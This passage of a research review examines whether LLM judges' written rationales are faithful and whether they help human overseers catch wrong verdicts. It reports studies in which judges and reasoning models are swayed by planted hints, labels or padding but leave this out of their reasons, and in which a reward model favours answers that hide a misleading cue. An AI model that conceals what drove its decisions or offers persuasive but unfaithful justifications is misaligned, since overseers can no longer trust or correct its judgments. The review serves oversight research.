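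DeCert also made judges' reasons more like people's, although its training used no human rationales. Measured against individual points made by HelpSteer3 annotators, average precision rose from 0.21 before training to 0.26 after it. It reached 0.22 when Sun, Bai and colleagues left the pairs in which both verdicts were right out of training. They also edited responses to change an important fault. The Llama judge updated its assessment in 88.9% of these cases after DeCert, compared with 64.5% before.

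The graders also make mistakes. When Sun, Bai and colleagues planted flaws in rationales, the overall quality score dropped noticeably for 89.5% of those with invented evidence but only 67.4% of those with key issues removed. It also dropped for about a fifth of the rationales with true but irrelevant details added. The list of issues is the weakest part. On 500 items with human annotations, GPT-4o-mini found only 29% of the issues people had identified, and GPT-4o found 30%. Of the issues GPT-4o-mini listed, 32% matched a human one.

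DeCert's appeal is its low price. Listing the issues for 12,000 items with GPT-4o-mini costs about $6, assuming the model reads 2,000 tokens and writes 300 per item. At 90 cents each, 12,000 human rationales would cost $10,800. DeCert's other checks add to its cost, but they would have to cost over a thousand times as much as the lists to bring the total up to the price of human rationales.

### What machine-written reasons leave out

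A model that writes a reason for a given label can't correct the label if it is wrong. For the data without human comments, Lai and colleagues instruct Gemini not to decide the winner but to conclude that the labeled response is better. If one label in ten is wrong, one rationale in ten will support the worse response, probably in fluent prose. People can also justify choices they never made, as the choice blindness experiments showed. But Kutlu and colleagues found that workers' judgments were more reliable when they had to give rationales, and that benefit is lost if a machine adds the reasons afterwards. The break-even calculation also omits this benefit, so it may undervalue human rationales for tasks that involve checking.

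Machine-written reasons are also limited to what the model detects. On many tasks that seems to matter little. In MINT, annotators considered GPT-4's feedback at least as helpful as human feedback 91% of the time, and GPT-3.5 solved 33.6% of problems with GPT-4's feedback and 32.7% with people's. Evaluating a model with GPT-4's feedback cost about 7% as much as with human annotators. But MINT's problems had right answers, and the researchers warn that GPT-4 may be a poor substitute where feedback depends on nuanced judgments of human values. The choice of model also matters, since the success rate fell by 10 points when one version of GPT-3.5 gave feedback to another.

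In the nearest direct comparison for judges, Hong and colleagues' experiments with hints, short human rationales gave slightly better results than much longer rubrics from Claude Opus 4.8. The issues that GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o missed in the DeCert test also suggest that annotators notice things these models don't. Some of those issues may be trivial, but others may show what the annotators value, which a model can't reliably work out from the two responses alone.

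A developer can collect human rationales for only part of the dataset. If people explain a quarter of the pairs, the assumed budget covers about 7,100 labeled pairs, 1,800 of them with rationales, and a model such as MetaRM can estimate the reward for the rest. Even a developer who relies entirely on machine-written rationales needs some human ones to check them against. Five hundred would cost $450 at 90 cents each, and would be enough to estimate how often the machine misses the annotators' main reason to within about four percentage points.

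## Is a judge that explains itself easier to check?

Human rationales could be worth collecting even if they don't make a judge more accurate, as long as they teach it to give reasons that people can check. A scalar reward model outputs only a score, so the person checking it has only the responses to examine, whereas a generative judge also gives a reason.

An overseer could use a judge's stated reason to catch a wrong verdict, find a bias that affects many verdicts, contest a decision or repair the judge. Catching a wrong verdict only requires claims that are specific and easy to verify. In the oxygen example, anyone can confirm within seconds that Response 2 lists respiration, which supports the verdict even if the judge reached it for another reason. Finding a bias requires a faithful rationale, because a judge, like an annotator, can favor an answer for its length but cite its accuracy.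 Someone contesting a decision needs every reason that would have been enough on its own to produce it, and someone repairing the judge needs to know which mistakes recur and why.

### How researchers test faithfulness

Language models learn from text in which people defend their judgments with reasons that sound good, so they can write such a reason for almost any verdict, including one that depended on an answer's length or position. Researchers test whether a rationale is faithful by changing something, such as the order of the answers, and checking whether the verdict changes.

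One way to check an explanation is to change the feature the judge cites. If the judge prefers Response 1 because Response 2 uses capital letters, a researcher can make the letters lower-case and ask again. The judge may still have a good reason to prefer Response 1, since Response 2 still lists respiration, so it is better to measure the probability the judge gives to Response 1 than to look only at the verdict. If that probability doesn't fall, the capital letters probably had no influence. Sun, Bai and colleagues ran a test of this kind by editing important faults in responses. *RFEval* (2026) instead inserts altered reasoning and checks whether the model's answer follows it.

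Contradictions can also reveal an unfaithful rationale. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same answer to two contradictory questions and support it with different reasoning each time. Similarly, if a researcher reversed the order of two responses, a judge that always prefers the first would praise whichever response now comes first.

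The most common test is to plant a hint and check whether the model mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran this test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before their final answer. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and then with six kinds of hint toward a wrong option, such as a claim that a Stanford professor believed it. Answers changed to the hinted option in 10,276 cases, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate by model ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. By type of hint, it was 79.4% when the hint claimed to come from unauthorized access to the answer key, but 35.5% when it claimed that the model had picked the same option in an earlier conversation.

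These rates depend on what counts as an acknowledgment. A second method, which accepted certain key phrases and sent only unclear cases to other models, gave 82.6% overall. For the professor hint, it gave 97.3%, compared with Sonnet's 53.9%. The gap is probably because a model can mention the professor without saying that the professor's opinion decided the answer.

An overseer who sees only the finished rationale, not the chain of thought, also loses much of the evidence. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression, but a final answer to a multiple-choice question is short and leaves out most of the preceding reasoning.

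### Do judges mention what swayed them?

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, ran a similar test on six judges. The judges compared 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of explanations from Reddit, and 100 pairs of stories from LitBench. Below the two texts, the prompt gave each an invented label, such as its date or its author's education. The researchers then swapped the labels and measured how much more often a judge chose the same text when it had the more favorable label.

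In an earlier and smaller version, *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), GPT-4o chose the first ELI5 answer 72% of the time when the label dated it to 2025 and the other to 1950, but 42% of the time with the dates reversed. Yet neither GPT-4o nor Gemini 2.5 Flash mentioned the dates or any other label in any rationale in that study.

In the larger study, the judges' choices shifted by an average of about 18 points on ELI5 and 23 on LitBench, while about 10% of the rationales on ELI5 and 2% on LitBench mentioned the label. The most extreme cases were on LitBench, where Claude 3 Haiku's choices shifted by 71 points toward the story with the newer date, but its rationales never mentioned the dates. Labels for gender and ethnicity had little consistent effect on either dataset.

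However, a faithful judge wouldn't mention the label every time. Suppose swapping the labels reverses the verdict in 30 of 100 comparisons. In each of those 30, one of the two verdicts matches what the judge would have chosen without labels, so the labels changed 30 of the 200 verdicts, or 15%. By this standard, an 18-point shift should produce mentions in about 9% of rationales, close to the 10% found for ELI5. But two judges, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-235B, wrote over 90% of those mentions, and the other four mentioned labels in about 1% of their rationales. Qwen also mentioned ethnicity in 46% of its ELI5 rationales, although those labels shifted its choices by only 3 points. So whether a rationale mentions a label doesn't show whether the label affected the verdict.

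The prompt may have discouraged the judge from mentioning what influenced it, because it asked for the verdict first and then a brief reason, and told the judge to consider correctness and clarity. The models are also old now. Neither study tested whether rationales mention the order of the responses, which is one of the best-known influences on judges.

### Writing the evidence before the verdict

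If a judge gives its verdict first, its rationale can only defend that verdict. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested whether reversing the order helps. Five small open models compared two paraphrases of the same summary, so neither should have won. With one prompt, the judge had to give a verdict and a short explanation. With another, it first had to write notes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, each with a quoted passage. It then had to score the summaries from those notes alone, without changing them, before choosing one.

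Tapwal and colleagues gave the judges false labels about what kind of system had written each summary, then revealed the true ones. After the reveal, the judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts with the ordinary prompt and 5% to 22% with fixed notes. Padding one summary with repetition moved 4% to 11% of verdicts toward it with the ordinary prompt and at most 2% with fixed notes. The share of explanations that echoed the padding, for example by praising a summary's detail, was 30% to 55% with the ordinary prompt and 15% to 26% with fixed notes.

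A third prompt told the judge to consider the same four criteria but didn't require fixed notes. This made padding more effective, moving 9% to 14% of verdicts. Criteria alone may give a judge more ways to praise length, whereas it is harder to find a passage to quote in support of a merit that isn't there.

The results have no margins of error, and some are puzzling. With the ordinary prompt, true labels moved verdicts toward the summary the labels favored, but false labels barely did. Without labels, judges with fixed notes also declared a tie in 82% to 94% of cases. A tie is the right verdict for paraphrases, but the same tendency could hide real differences between responses.

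A judge that scores every criterion may not base its overall verdict on those scores. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) reports that criterion scores explained 74% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's overall verdicts but 10% for DeepSeek-R1-32B. Some of the unexplained variation could be noise, but a reader would still learn little about DeepSeek's verdicts from its scores.

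A judge can also score each criterion accurately without stating how it weighed them. In a travel-planning example in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026), Response A wins by 0.70 to 0.30 under one weighting of the criteria, and Response B wins by the same margin under another. The rubric gives no weights, so the judge has to choose some. A rationale that lists what each response does well can be entirely true and still leave out why one merit outweighed another.

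### Do human rationales improve the explanations?

Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019), in *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, tested this using the highlighted film reviews from Zaidan and colleagues. They trained two classifiers that give each sentence a weight and combine the sentences by weight. One learned its weights from the human highlights and the other from the labels alone. Each classifier's explanation was the three sentences it weighted most heavily.

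Workers compared the two explanations for 166 reviews that both classifiers had labeled correctly, and chose the one that better supported the label. They preferred the explanation from the classifier trained on highlights for 43% of the reviews and the other explanation for 20%, and considered the two equal for the rest. The classifier trained on labels alone tended to pick sentences about the plot, while the one trained on highlights picked opinions, such as a remark that the performances were "absolutely breathtaking".

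The workers judged how well the sentences supported the label, not whether the sentences had produced it. When both classifiers were wrong, the one trained on highlights tended to pick sentences that supported the wrong label, while the other more often picked sentences that supported the right one. That would be a serious disadvantage for an overseer, because the better explanation would hide the error. But the published accuracies imply that this happened on only nine reviews, and Strout and colleagues call the analysis inconclusive. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with free-text rationales and modern judges.

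### Do rationales help people catch mistakes?

Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, had people answer a question, read a model's rationale and answer again. They counted a rationale as useful if it turned a wrong answer into a right one. On one set of questions, 18% of the rationales were useful, and people gave a wrong answer after reading 35% of them. On the other set, 15% were useful, and people gave a wrong answer after reading 55%. In the remaining cases, people were right both before and after.

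The figures are low partly because they include cases where the person was already right and couldn't be corrected. Among people who started out wrong, the rationales corrected at least a third on one set and at least a fifth on the other. The models were GPT-3 and two versions of T5, which answered only 56% to 67% of the questions correctly, so current models would probably do much better.

Two other findings are more relevant to judges. A rationale's similarity to the dataset's reference rationale barely predicted whether it helped people (0.04 and 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1), though this measured similar wording, and matching individual points might predict usefulness better. Some rationales also led people to the right answer through false claims. Asked whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance, people corrected their answer to "yes" after reading that the movement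 began in the late 1600s, when it actually began in the twentieth century.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, is the closest test of people overseeing a judge. The researchers built an AI fact-checker that searches the web, selects quotations, writes its reasoning and decides whether a sentence is accurate. On 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, the fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of people was right 71.3%.

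Jain and colleagues then gave different groups of people different parts of the fact-checker's output for those difficult sentences. The search results and quotations alone raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the fact-checker was right. When it was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help, so the evidence did no harm. Adding the written reasoning and the verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the fact-checker was right. When it was wrong, people who saw these additions were significantly less accurate than those without help, and the gains and losses roughly canceled out. Reasoning without the verdict caused no clear harm but didn't clearly improve overall accuracy.

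In a later round, when people from the same pool had more practice, evidence no longer made a significant difference, and the full output with reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, likewise warns that people given an answer with a persuasive explanation may always defer to the AI.

Explanations did much better in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. People who saw the AI's answer with an explanation written by a language model scored 72.5%, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only the answer. On questions the AI got wrong, the two groups scored 47.5% and 27.5%. Explanations written by experts helped less, and people who saw them scored 55.5% overall. The reported statistics imply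 fewer than a hundred participants across four groups, so the exact sizes of these gaps are uncertain.

The tasks may explain the different results. An LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to check an argument, so a reader can spot a bad step in the explanation. To check a claim about the world, a person has to search for evidence, and a confident explanation can make the search seem unnecessary. If this is right, rationales should help overseers most when the rationales refer to something in the prompt or the responses. Vague praise such as "Response B is more detailed", which judges drift toward under outcome-only training, would also be a problem for oversight because it gives an overseer little to check.

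In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained an OpenAI model, CriticGPT, to quote part of a program and explain what is wrong with it. Experienced contractors, who took a median of 50 minutes to review a program, wrote more complete critiques when they started from CriticGPT's comments than when they worked alone. They also deleted many of its comments, so the joint critiques had fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's own, though more than those written by people working alone.

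CriticGPT also seemed to find errors that people had missed in tasks other than coding. McAleese and colleagues ran it on ChatGPT training data that an annotator had rated "flawless", and had people review the answers in which it reported a problem. These reviewers agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique, they found a problem that serious in 6% of cases. The gap probably overstates how much CriticGPT helped, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged, and its critiques may have persuaded some reviewers that minor faults were serious.

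### Contesting a verdict and repairing the judge

A true reason can be useless to someone who wants a different outcome. Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, gives the example of a family whose application for US public housing fails because their assets exceed $100,000. They also own a suitable home, which alone disqualifies them. A language model's explanation that their assets are too high is correct, but if they reduce their assets and apply again, they will still be rejected.

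An explanation of a denial helps the applicant only if it cites at least one thing they can change in every independent reason for the denial. Arunkumar tested 20 models on seven sets of rules for software access and public benefits. When a denial had only one reason, checking whether the explanation cited a true reason predicted well whether it would help, at least for the smaller models. When there were several reasons, the same check did no better than chance. The strongest models gave helpful explanations for 92% to 99% of the denials with several reasons, but the weakest did so for only 23%. Asking for every reason improved the explanations of all the open models that had room to improve.

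Although these were fixed rules rather than judgments of quality, an author contesting a judge's verdict can face the same problem. In the oxygen example, a rationale that mentions only the capital letters is true, but an author who corrected them would still have the error about respiration. Human rationales may teach judges to leave out faults in this way, since annotators asked for one or two sentences often give only the decisive one. A judge meant to support appeals would need either reference rationales that list every serious fault or an instruction to list them all.

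Rationales have helped fix a judge at least once. In *TASTE*, the models' justifications suggested that they were giving one criterion too much weight. Accuracy rose on a small set of pairs when Baig and colleagues removed the research question from the input, which supported that hypothesis. Suggesting hypotheses to test is a good use for rationales that may be unfaithful, because a wrong hypothesis wastes only one experiment.

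Reading thousands of rationales is slow, so some researchers try to summarize a judge's behavior in a few rules. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) did this for judges that detect harmful content. In a user study, people found the rules significantly more useful than those from a simpler method, but their understanding of the judge improved only marginally. The rules matched the judge's behavior closely, but participants struggled to follow them. These results don't show whether the rules help people repair the judge.

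### Learning to sound right

A judge rewarded for human-sounding reasons may learn to sound right without judging any better. The reward depends on the text of the rationale, and *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that a reward model given only text can't distinguish real reasoning from a justification added afterwards.

The reward could even discourage faithful rationales. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) used GPT-4o as a reward model to compare answers that acknowledged a misleading cue with answers that did not. GPT-4o preferred the answers without the acknowledgment 63% of the time when Google's Gemini reasoning model wrote them and 71% of the time when Alibaba's Qwen did. Rewards for matching human reasons could have the same effect. Annotators almost never write that they chose a response because it came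 first, so a judge that gave this reason would match no human rationale and earn no reward.

Some evidence counts against the objection. RationaleRM raised accuracy on benchmarks with known answers, and R-Align's judges produced better language models in RLHF, including on mathematics. The judges therefore learned more than how to sound right, and neither method rewards a persuasive rationale for the wrong response. But these results don't show how training changes the rationales judges give when they are still wrong. If it makes those rationales more convincing, as it may have done for Strout and colleagues' nine reviews, a judge could become more accurate and also harder to correct.

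Researchers could test this by using planted labels and padding before and after training the judge on human reasons. If the verdicts shifted as much as before while the rationales matched human reasons more closely, training would only have made the influence harder to detect. Researchers could also use known errors, as they did for CriticGPT. Contractors inserted bugs into programs and described each one as if they had found it in a review, so the researchers knew what a correct critique had to contain. Longer critiques caught more of these bugs but also reported more that didn't exist. A judge could likewise raise its score by listing many human-sounding faults, so a test has to count false claims as well as matches.

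The most direct test would ask people to accept or reject a judge's verdicts before and after it is trained on human rationales, but nobody appears to have run it. Suppose a judge makes 1,000 verdicts, of which 150 are wrong. With its original rationales, overseers accept 90% of the right verdicts and 50% of the wrong ones, so 765 of the 840 they accept are right, or 91%. After the training, they accept 98% of the right verdicts and 80% of the wrong ones. They agree with the judge more often, but only 833 of the 953 verdicts they accept are right, or 87%, and they accept 120 wrong verdicts instead of 75.
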